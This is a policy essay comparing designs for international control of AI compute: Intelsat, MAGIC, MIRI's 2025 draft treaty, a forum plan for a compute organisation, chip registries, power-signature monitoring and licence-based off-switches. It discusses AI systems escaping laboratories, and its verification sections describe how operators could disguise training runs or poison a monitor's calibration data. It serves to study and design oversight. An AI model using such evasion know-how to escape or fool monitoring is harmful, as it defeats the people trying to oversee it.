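### How the original Intelsat worked

In April 1961 the Soviet Union sent the first human into space, and President John F. Kennedy asked his advisers how the United States could win the space race. One answer was to build a global network of communications satellites, a field in which the United States was ahead. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), without government action the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network mainly for rich countries. The US government wanted a network that would also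 reach developing countries and draw them away from the Soviet Union.

Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to build the network with other countries. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated with the Americans as a group. The US government kept the talks out of the UN, where the Soviet Union could have delayed them and poorer countries would have asked for one vote per country. It also brought in Canada, Australia and Japan to balance Europe's influence.

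The result was an interim agreement signed in August 1964. Members owned the satellites jointly and paid for them in proportion to their expected use. Their votes matched their payments. Comsat managed the system under a committee of members. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 votes out of 100 for the United States, 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany.

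Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes in addition to the American ones. The European members together had 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States needed some European support to reach the threshold. But if the committee had not decided after 60 days, the threshold for the most urgent of these matters fell to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply, so Europe could delay the project but not stop it. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, which kept the American share above 50 per cent.

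Intelsat moved quickly under these terms. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The committee made most decisions unanimously.

The Americans had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later in return for their early control. As they expected, they lost influence. The definitive agreement of INTELSAT (1971), which took effect in 1973, limited each member of the new board to 40 per cent of the votes. A major decision could also pass if all but three members supported it, however many votes those three had. The United States therefore needed three allies to block one. An assembly in which each country had one vote advised on general policy and decided on amendments. Comsat gradually gave up the management.

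By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members, and Comsat still had the largest investment share, at 19 per cent, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). Some of Intelsat's owners complained that decisions took too long. Undersea cables had taken much of its telephone business, and private satellite companies wanted an end to its tax exemption and its immunity from lawsuits. The US Congress argued in a report that no competitor in a mature market should have these privileges, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

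Intelsat's history supports MacAskill's point about speed, since a small group of countries agreed on its terms within two years and one dominant member then led the work. It also shows that a dominant country may agree to share a strategic technology without outside pressure, because the United States committed to an international system before consulting anyone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

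Intelsat could serve civilians without revealing much of military value, because the armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets. With AI, the same model that answers a bank's customers may also find weaknesses in another country's defences, so governments will hesitate to share it even with allies. Forethought suggests a small founding group with full access to the technology and a wider group with less access.

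The Americans also depended less on their allies in 1964 than they do now. They needed foreign permission for ground stations and radio frequencies, but they could build and launch the satellites themselves. For AI they need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives the allies more bargaining power but may also lead them to hold out longer for a better deal.

The comparison is weakest on timing. MacAskill's treaty is also an interim arrangement, which members would have to replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could accept poor terms and wait. With AI, the lead may grow. If the project succeeded, the United States would hold most of the votes in an organisation that owned systems able to do nearly all human work. The United States might also by then have enough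 chips to do without Dutch machines. The other founders would therefore be renegotiating when they had least to offer. They would have to rely on the off-switches, the split weights and the founders' veto, so the draft treaty's omission of all three is a serious fault.

A second danger is that the organisation becomes too powerful. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government. MacAskill wants an AI that is loyal to no single country or person, and he prefers a coalition of democracies because each member would fear the others enough to insist on checks. His reasoning is plausible for nine governments of roughly similar strength, but less so when one has a majority and half the machines.

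China would be the hardest country to include. It could join only by buying shares, and it would have to stop its own frontier training in exchange for votes that could never block the founding members when they were united. China has its own chips and developers and would almost certainly refuse. The project would then cut it off from AI-related trade and pull further ahead, which would give China reasons to race, spy or threaten the data centres. MacAskill hopes that a share of the benefits will make cooperation more attractive than sabotage. But China already suspects the United States of trying to hold it back, so it is unlikely to trust an American-controlled board's promise of profits.

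### Three other projects

Other proposed joint projects would begin more gradually or do without the United States. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European laboratory near Geneva where many countries share expensive physics equipment (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. Abecassis and colleagues propose a multinational project for what they call bridge powers, countries with strong AI research that cannot keep up with the leaders alone.

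| Project | Members | Who decides | Does it need a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then buyers of shares | A board of governments, with a US majority | Not in principle, but MacAskill expects that a sudden event might make it possible |
| CERN for AI | A few countries and companies, eventually all countries | Still open, with wider approval for riskier decisions | No, members add resources step by step |
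| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Governments and companies, under US leadership | No, it starts with a pilot |
| Bridge-power project | Middle powers, without the United States or China | Managers with day-to-day freedom, under member states' supervision | No, the authors want to begin at once |

Brundage wants the members to secure their chips and data centres first, then work together on safety, then jointly build more capable AI. They would then distribute the benefits, for example by giving the world access to weaker versions of the best models. Security comes first because a pool of everyone's best methods would be a tempting target for thieves. He also suggests that the project divide its technical secrets among separate teams, so that one spy could not steal them all.

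Brundage wants members to start with small commitments so that no one takes a large risk. One company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. Even if the five largest American developers each gave just 1 per cent of the compute they used at the end of 2025, the project would have about 61,000 H100-equivalents, which could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about three months if they ran at full rated speed.

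Gradual growth is vulnerable because it depends on companies wanting to continue. They may gladly share 1 per cent of their compute for safety research but refuse to share the compute that earns their revenue. Brundage argues that they might still join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation. A crisis would strengthen that motive, so the plan might advance fastest after a crisis, though it does not require one.

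Brundage answers the fear of concentrated power by saying that many people can share decisions about machines kept in one place. Higher-stakes decisions could require approval from more groups, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He doesn't specify the voting rules, which makes his proposal easier to support than MacAskill's but harder to judge. To address concerns about bureaucracy, he would leave companies the work they do well, such as chip design, and settle in advance how to wind the project up if it fails. He would start with the Five Eyes and the chip-making countries, but does not want to put off the question of China for long.

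Belfield's partnership puts agreements with adversaries last. It would begin with a pilot project, increase investment as members learned from it, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place in a few highly secure facilities. The main reward for joining would be access to advanced chips, which a wider system of export controls would deny to countries without proper safety regulation. Belfield warns that building such institutions may take years or decades. He also assumes that better AI will keep needing much more compute, and calculates that a single training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents. If methods that need less compute caught up, governments would have less reason to share the cost and would find it much harder to detect secret projects.

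Abecassis and colleagues think that bridge powers should not wait for the United States, because countries that rent American or Chinese models can lose access to them and countries that avoid them may fall behind. They published this argument in November 2025, and seven months later the American order that shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models showed how quickly access can end. They also doubt that countries can rely on openly published models, because governments may forbid their release once they become dangerous enough.

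The members would run a few core facilities together, spread other work across their countries, and share costs, data and licences. They would rent foreign-owned compute for no longer than necessary. The blueprint projects that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Several rich countries could cover these costs together.

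A joint project would find it harder to keep up with the leading American developers than to pay for one large machine. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027 with at least 100,000 AI chips each, or at least half a million in all. The five largest American developers already used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The blueprint relies on cleverer methods and talent to close the gap. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who moved to California long ago and might not return. The chips would also come mostly from American companies, so the US government could still slow the project.

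Such a project would give its members shared control over their own machines and a fallback if a crisis cut them off from American models. They would still have no control over the data centres where an accident with frontier AI is most likely to start. At best, the project would make its members more useful partners, and therefore stronger negotiators, when the United States wanted help after a crisis.

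### Buying shares instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a way to spread the benefits of AI without a joint project. In his model of open global investment, people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The companies would stay private, and the government of their home country would regulate and tax them. A risky step would need the approval of both the company's leadership and that government, whereas in a national project it would need only the government's.

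This arrangement requires no treaty and little public money, and the companies' present owners have less reason to oppose it than they would nationalisation. Any government with a pension or sovereign wealth fund could start immediately. It also avoids the need for the weighted board, since ordinary company law already defines what shareholders may do.

One objection is that it would make the founders and early investors of AI companies extremely rich, even if their race had put everyone else in danger. The host government could tax the largest gains more heavily, but foreigners would have no claim on that revenue. Countries too poor to invest would get nothing unless somebody gave them shares.

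The more important limit for control over compute is that shareholders cannot overrule a government. If foreign governments had together owned 30 per cent of Anthropic in June 2026, they would have received their share of any profits, but the American order would still have barred their citizens from using the two models. In a crisis, the host government alone would decide which data centres to shut down and whom the remaining ones should serve.

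## How would a body that holds compute in order to restrain its use work?

MacAskill, Brundage and Belfield want states to gather compute in order to build better AI. Other proposals call for gathering it to prevent anyone from training dangerous AI, or to limit that training to one closely watched laboratory. Such a body has to keep its members from using machines they could use profitably, while each member worries that another is cheating.

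### A single laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations. Governments would enforce the ban through cloud companies, which already track the size of training runs for business purposes. Governments would also check one another's enforcement, and would later control sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

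The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and have no connection to the internet. Its researchers would work in separate groups, undergo strict background checks and promise not to join similar projects afterwards. They would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023, look for safer ways to build them, and attempt more capable models only after proving these safe. Members would share the benefits, which would probably be scientific discoveries at first. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the laboratory with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers could work without racing anyone. The plan also includes a kill switch for halting development or withdrawing a model in an emergency.

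The laboratory's exemption from the ban is the proposal's weak point. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory would not know either. A system that escaped from it would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a company. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that the laboratory would pause whenever it could not prove a system safe. But the laboratory's own staff would judge the proof, and they would have an interest in continuing.

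The moratorium proposal gives little detail on how members would vote and does not address political feasibility. In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries would first pass national bans and then build a treaty on them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took up the moratorium as a "concrete and promising" proposal.

### The draft agreement of 2025

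In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the ban without the laboratory. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which the team thinks may take decades. The treaty's rules for a training run depend on the run's size.

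| Operations in the run | Rule | Time needed with 16 H100s | Time needed with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods | A week to two years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with exemptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years | More than 28 hours |

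The ban starts at 10^24 operations, far below current practice. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many, and MacAskill's limit of 10^27 is a thousand times higher. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

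Within 120 days, each state would have to house every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) at sites that it declares and inspectors can monitor. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Moving chips after that would require permission. If inspectors could not determine what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

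A cap on training alone would soon fail because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in four years 16 H100s could achieve in nine days what takes 10^24 operations today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each government would need an agency to explain the limits and punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries.

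These limits on research would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new method. The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but finds no way to avoid it.

The draft focuses on training partly because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research simply by running. That judgement is out of date, since AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research. Governments would therefore also need to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive.

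### Two governments at the top

An Executive Council would make the main decisions. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Each could also veto any decision by the Technical Body, which would run the inspections and keep the registers. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once.

In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so Washington or Beijing could end a stricter limit in the middle of a crisis by withholding consent.

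The Council could also amend the treaty by itself. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and France could not overrule either.

The United States and China would give up much less. Each would let the other block medium-sized training runs on its territory but would keep a veto over every change to the rules. The arrangement between the two would be intergovernmental. All other members would have to obey decisions they had no part in making, and they would lack the independent executive and court that gave small countries some protection in the Coal and Steel Community.

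States and companies would still own the data centres, and each government would enforce the rules at home. This is still a form of pooling, because the inspectors could refuse a run.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects other countries to join because members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members might ban imports of their AI services. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

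### An organisation that keeps the machines

An online forum post from 2026 sets out one author's personal plan for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The author says they are unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

The organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few sites, beginning with the largest existing training centres. This compute would include machines for running models as well as training them. Only the organisation could supervise the development of the most advanced AI. Its executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, with wide powers to act quickly. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliamentary body could dismiss them.

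Members would run the organisation's models on its machines for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor their use. Each member's quota of computing time would depend on population, need and other factors. The author argues that populous countries will refuse any lasting system that gives them less compute per person than other countries. But the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and roughly three quarters of its AI compute, so it would lose a great deal under any quota based mainly on population.

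Penalties would increase with the severity of the offence. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases to ordinary computing power. Stronger penalties would need more votes.

A large enough minority of member states could order a pause in AI development against the wishes of the executive. A minority (about 30 per cent of members in the proposal's example) could also trigger remote off-switches in data centres.

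The paper compares the first of these powers with the way ministers could restrain the High Authority. But when ministers disagreed in 1959, the mines kept running, whereas disagreement under the new plan would leave the machines idle. That is sensible if the danger is a system out of control, but harmful if hospitals need the computing time.

As the situation stabilised, states would regain control over part of the compute and the organisation would turn mainly to monitoring. The paper gives no date for this. States would have less control over the returned machines than before, because they would use them to run the organisation's models for approved purposes, not to train advanced models of their own.

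### One suspected training run under both designs

Suppose each system has 40 members. An engineer tells the Canadian government that a forbidden training run has begun in a data hall in Brazil, which holds 10,000 H100-equivalents and which Brazil never declared.

Under the 2025 draft, the engineer could claim asylum and protection as a whistleblower. Canada could ask Brazil for an explanation, due within five days, or immediately request an inspection. The United States and China would both have to approve the inspection. Brazil would then have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but could reject individual inspectors. If the Council found a violation, it could make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

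Ten thousand chips would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. If Canada waited five days for an explanation, the run could use more than four times the permitted amount before anyone asked for an inspection. But the limit is so low that inspectors would still have time to stop a run on the scale of Grok 4's training, which would take the same chips about 19 months.

If the hall were in Texas, China could ask for an inspection, but the United States could block both the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty. China would receive everything the Technical Body knew and could use its own intelligence services, but it could not make the Council act. The inspection procedure is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build a dangerous system in secret. The founders of the IEA avoided a similar problem by letting emergency measures go ahead unless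 enough members voted to stop them. Scher and colleagues could adopt the same rule for inspections, at least if the Council had more than two members.

Under the forum plan, the organisation would know much about its own sites but might know nothing of the hall in Brazil. It could again first learn of the hall from the engineer, a state's intelligence service or records of missing chips. Members might vote to cut Brazil off from the best models, but this would do little to stop a country that was training its own. At the suggested threshold, 12 of the 40 members could order the hall's chips shut off. The host country could not veto the order, even if it were the United States.

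Such a vote could stop a run within hours if the chips had a working off-switch that the host state had not disabled. Chips that a government had hidden from the start are the least likely to have such a switch. The forum plan also offers an accused state less protection than the 2025 draft. Under the draft, inspectors would normally visit the site before the Council punished anyone, while the forum plan gives little detail on how members would examine the evidence before switching off a country's machines.

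### Ending the race or creating a prize

Supporters of concentration argue that competition itself is the danger. If several states are racing, each has a reason to skip safety work and leave more decisions to AI, because a cautious state would fall behind. The forum author believes that a body with most of the world's compute could pause without losing to a rival. Concentration would also leave fewer places from which a system could escape and fewer sites to guard against theft.

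The opposite worry is that if one organisation held the best models and most of the machines, a government, faction or group of insiders could take it over, and nobody outside it could match them. Today a thief who stole one company's model would still face several competitors with models nearly as good.

Private competition does not remove this risk. Scher and colleagues think that between one and ten people at a company could otherwise control the first superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that company boards were not designed to govern political power and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. This is a reason to prefer public to private control, but it does not show that one public body is safer than several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that the choice needs more analysis and rejects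 the idea that centralisation is inevitable.

The gain from taking over a joint body depends largely on what it holds. Someone who took over the Technical Body in the 2025 draft would get registers of the world's chips and some power to stop training runs. That body would own no data centres and develop no models, so it could not use advanced AI against its members. The forum author's organisation would have the best models and most of the machines, so it would be far more valuable to take over, as would the laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

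Even the 2025 draft creates a prize for the host states, though a smaller one. Moving scattered chips into known sites makes them easier to inspect, but also easier for the host government to seize. The United States, as the largest host, could take over the sites on its soil if it chose to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each side shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft's withdrawal rules.

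Concentrating compute also might not end the race. If China stayed outside, members would slow down while Chinese developers caught up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges this danger and would respond by denying chips to outsiders, but that would work less well against a country that makes its own. Members might also compete over where to put the joint sites and who runs them, since both would matter if the body collapsed.

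A body that only restrains AI development seems safer than one that also builds advanced AI, because anyone who seized control of it would have much less to use. But its members would gain no new systems for defending themselves against a secret project, and they would have to trust that inspectors could find such a project.

### How far the safeguards go

The forum author addresses the fear of capture mainly by letting states stop the organisation from outside. If one country gained influence over its executive, 30 per cent of the members could still switch off the machines. This protects against a corrupt majority as well as a corrupt executive. It would fail if whoever captured the organisation had already disabled the switches or copied the weights to machines elsewhere. Members might also hesitate to switch off the machines because their own hospitals and banks had come to rely on the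 organisation's models.

Fixed terms offer weaker protection. They prevent leaders from staying for decades and let governments replace them without a scandal. But AI could advance a long way during the six-year term of the old High Authority, or even the four-year term of the Director-General in the 2025 draft. The Council could recall a Director-General early, but only if both the United States and China agreed, so an official who favoured one of them would probably keep the job.

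The forum plan would also forbid the organisation to use advanced AI except for a few purposes, including developing safe AI, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pathogens, and other tasks that members approve for a limited time. The rule would stop the executive from openly using its models to run economies or spy on governments. But defence work is a large exception, because a model that finds weaknesses to repair them can also find them for an attacker. Outside officials would need to see what the models did and have enough expertise to recognise a forbidden use. The 2025 draft avoids most of this problem because its Technical Body would test models but not develop any.

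### Could a minority abuse the halt?

A low threshold for halting AI development gives power to countries that may not use it responsibly. A group of states could demand money, more computing time or support in an unrelated dispute by threatening to switch off a competitor's data centre. The forum author thinks 30 per cent is high enough to prevent a handful of countries from doing this. That depends on how the organisation counts votes, which the author does not specify.

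With one vote per country and 190 members, 57 states (30 per cent) could order a halt, including many with hardly any AI compute and little to lose. If votes were weighted by share of compute, the United States could halt everyone else on its own, but China would need other states' support to halt anyone. If votes were weighted by population, India and China could order a halt together, since they have about 35 per cent of the world's people.

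If a halt proved unnecessary, operators could restart the machines after losing some days of work, but if the body missed a warning about a system out of control, the harm might be too severe for a restart to matter. This favours a fairly low threshold for a first, short halt. It does not justify letting the same minority keep the machines off for months, because the economic damage would grow and the threat of a halt would become more useful for blackmail.

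The author accepts that the threshold could be higher, possibly above 50 per cent. That would make the halt harder to abuse, but the halt would no longer protect members from a captured majority. A better compromise would let 30 per cent stop the machines for a few days and require a majority to extend the halt. The 2025 draft contains similar limits. Emergency changes expire after 30 days, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Members could also limit the minority's power to training runs, so that a dispute over one new model would not cut off the services that hospitals and banks already use.

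## How could others control chips that stand on one state's soil?

All the designs so far would give foreign governments votes, inspections or switches to control data centres in another country. But the host state, where the data centre stands, has police and soldiers who can enter the building, and it usually controls the power supply. It could therefore keep the machines running even after losing a vote.

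Egypt similarly took control of the Suez Canal in 1956. An international company with mainly British and French shareholders had the right to run the canal until 1968, but President Nasser nationalised the company in July, and Egyptian officials took over its offices the same day. Britain, France and Israel invaded, then withdrew under American and Soviet pressure. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

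A data centre depends more on outside supplies than a canal does. It needs spare parts, software updates and, within a few years, new chips, and most countries import all of these. If the host state seizes a data centre, foreign governments keep some influence as long as they hold something the host needs and cannot take by force, such as a digital key or the next generation of chips. They would have less influence over the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and over China, which makes some of its own.

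### Taking control from private owners

Before a government can share control over a data centre, it usually has to get that control from a company. In the United States, the mildest tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president make companies prioritise certain contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The act defines national defence to include helping a foreign country with critical infrastructure, so a president might be able to use it to find computing time for French hospitals. It is less suited to stopping a training run, because Congress wrote it mainly to get things produced.

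Seizing a whole site needs clearer authority. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes for public use. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. A cloud company whose customers left during a seizure could make a similar claim. The chips alone would be expensive, since 10,000 H100s were worth over $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

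Congress has considered a narrower power. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, but it exempts incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so it might not have applied to the break-ins that began in security tests that summer. It also leaves open who may use the chips after a model stops.

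China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation, once it has ordered mobilisation. Beijing often doesn't need this law because state-owned telecommunications companies run many of the country's data centres. In the EU, requisition mainly falls under national law because the treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission require some chip factories to fill priority orders first in a shortage, but gives it no such power over data centres.

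These powers would help a host government carry out a joint decision, but it could also use the same law to break one by taking back a jointly controlled site.

### Registries and location checks

A registry would give every chip an identity number and record its owner and location whenever it moved. Belfield proposes starting with the registry, then tracking chips through each sale with random audits, and later adding security features to the chips. No such international registry exists in 2026.

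Records also need checking against the real world. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes how Tavenner and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared five ways of doing this. They found that only visits by inspectors and "ping" checks were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. In a ping check, trusted servers send a signal to the chip and time the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem nearer than it is unless someone has copied its secret key to another machine. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

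Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software does part of this by showing where chips are and confirming their identity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software currently monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the world's AI chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software only reads data from the servers, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect.

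The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). The semiconductor industry's association called the act's requirements potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)).

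The Chip Security Act would be a poor basis for a joint registry because it would give information only to the US government. The text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* applies to chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one. The US government would learn where American chips are abroad, but other governments would learn nothing about chips in the United States. Rehman also notes that the text allows "periodic" audits, which might give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

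A host could defeat a registry by never declaring some chips, making its own, or disconnecting registered ones. Other countries would notice when disconnected chips stopped answering pings, but they would not know what the chips were doing.

### Inspectors on site

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check whether the results match. Inspectors would also check that any hardware they had ordered switched off stayed off.

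Supporters argue that inspecting chips abroad needs little new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares a secret training run at an inspected site to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. Inspectors could also question employees, as they do in banks and nuclear power plants. American officials and Nvidia already visit foreign customers to check that chips are where they should be, but no international inspectors check what the chips compute.

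A host can keep inspectors away from military sites or expel them. One commenter on *An International AI Slowdown* on the forum LessWrong doubts that security agencies would ever let outsiders see a classified data centre. An expulsion can at least alert other governments. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. But a host with 10,000 idle AI chips could exceed the draft agreement's training limit within three days.

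### Checking what the chips compute

Operators could declare what their chips are doing, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, warns that such reports cannot replace outside oversight. Researchers are therefore testing ways to check declarations without trusting the operator's software.

One approach is to infer what a chip is doing from its electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of computation unrelated to AI. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of these, the software detected at least 99 per cent of the training, even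 without earlier examples of that disguise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so an inspector using this method does not have to guess how an operator might cheat. During a day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

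The weak point is the original recording, part of which is used to set how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. Kimpson found that mixing about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of this calibration data could make the monitor miss a run that shared the chip with ordinary work, and no alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chip while they made the recording. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a hall with 10,000 chips.

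Inspectors may find it more practical to meter a whole building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When the meter took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

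Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but at least 87 per cent of such runs were still detectable over a full day. In small-scale tests, it also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. These numbers are encouraging, but the team had no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

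Another approach is to monitor the cables that carry data into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute a short digital fingerprint of all this traffic. The operator would keep the original data. An inspector could later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching data checked in a secure facility, without the inspector reading it. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of detecting it.

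The device would use simple optical splitters so that each side could see what the other received, and neither would have to trust a processor made by its rival, which might contain a hidden function. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device yet, but they expect that a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the monitored cables, but someone could still carry them out on a disk if nobody guarded the doors.

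### Off-switches

The simplest off-switch is a circuit breaker, but the host state can reset it. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence would be harder to take over. Its built-in software would stop it after a fixed period unless the owner supplied a new licence, and states could agree that each licence needed signatures from several of them. The host could not keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the internet, because the chip would still stop when its licence expired.

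With 30-day licences, a host that seized 10,000 H100s could still perform up to about 10^25 operations before the chips stopped, assuming they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. That is ten times the limit in the draft agreement. With one-day licences, the figure would fall to about 3.5 × 10^23, but a single missed renewal could shut down a hospital's computer systems.

More ambitious designs would restrict what a chip does without switching it off. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a secure processor that would monitor the data going to and from an AI chip and block computations that broke agreed rules. Several states could set the rules together and change them later. The processor could, for example, block a training run above a certain size until the developer had completed a safety test.

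None of these controls is in general use in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten find kill switches in four of the eight proposals they compare, but governments have no shared switch on the chips already installed. The Chip Security Act would only locate chips. According to Infobae, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check its licence before going online. The licence would be American and would give other countries no say.

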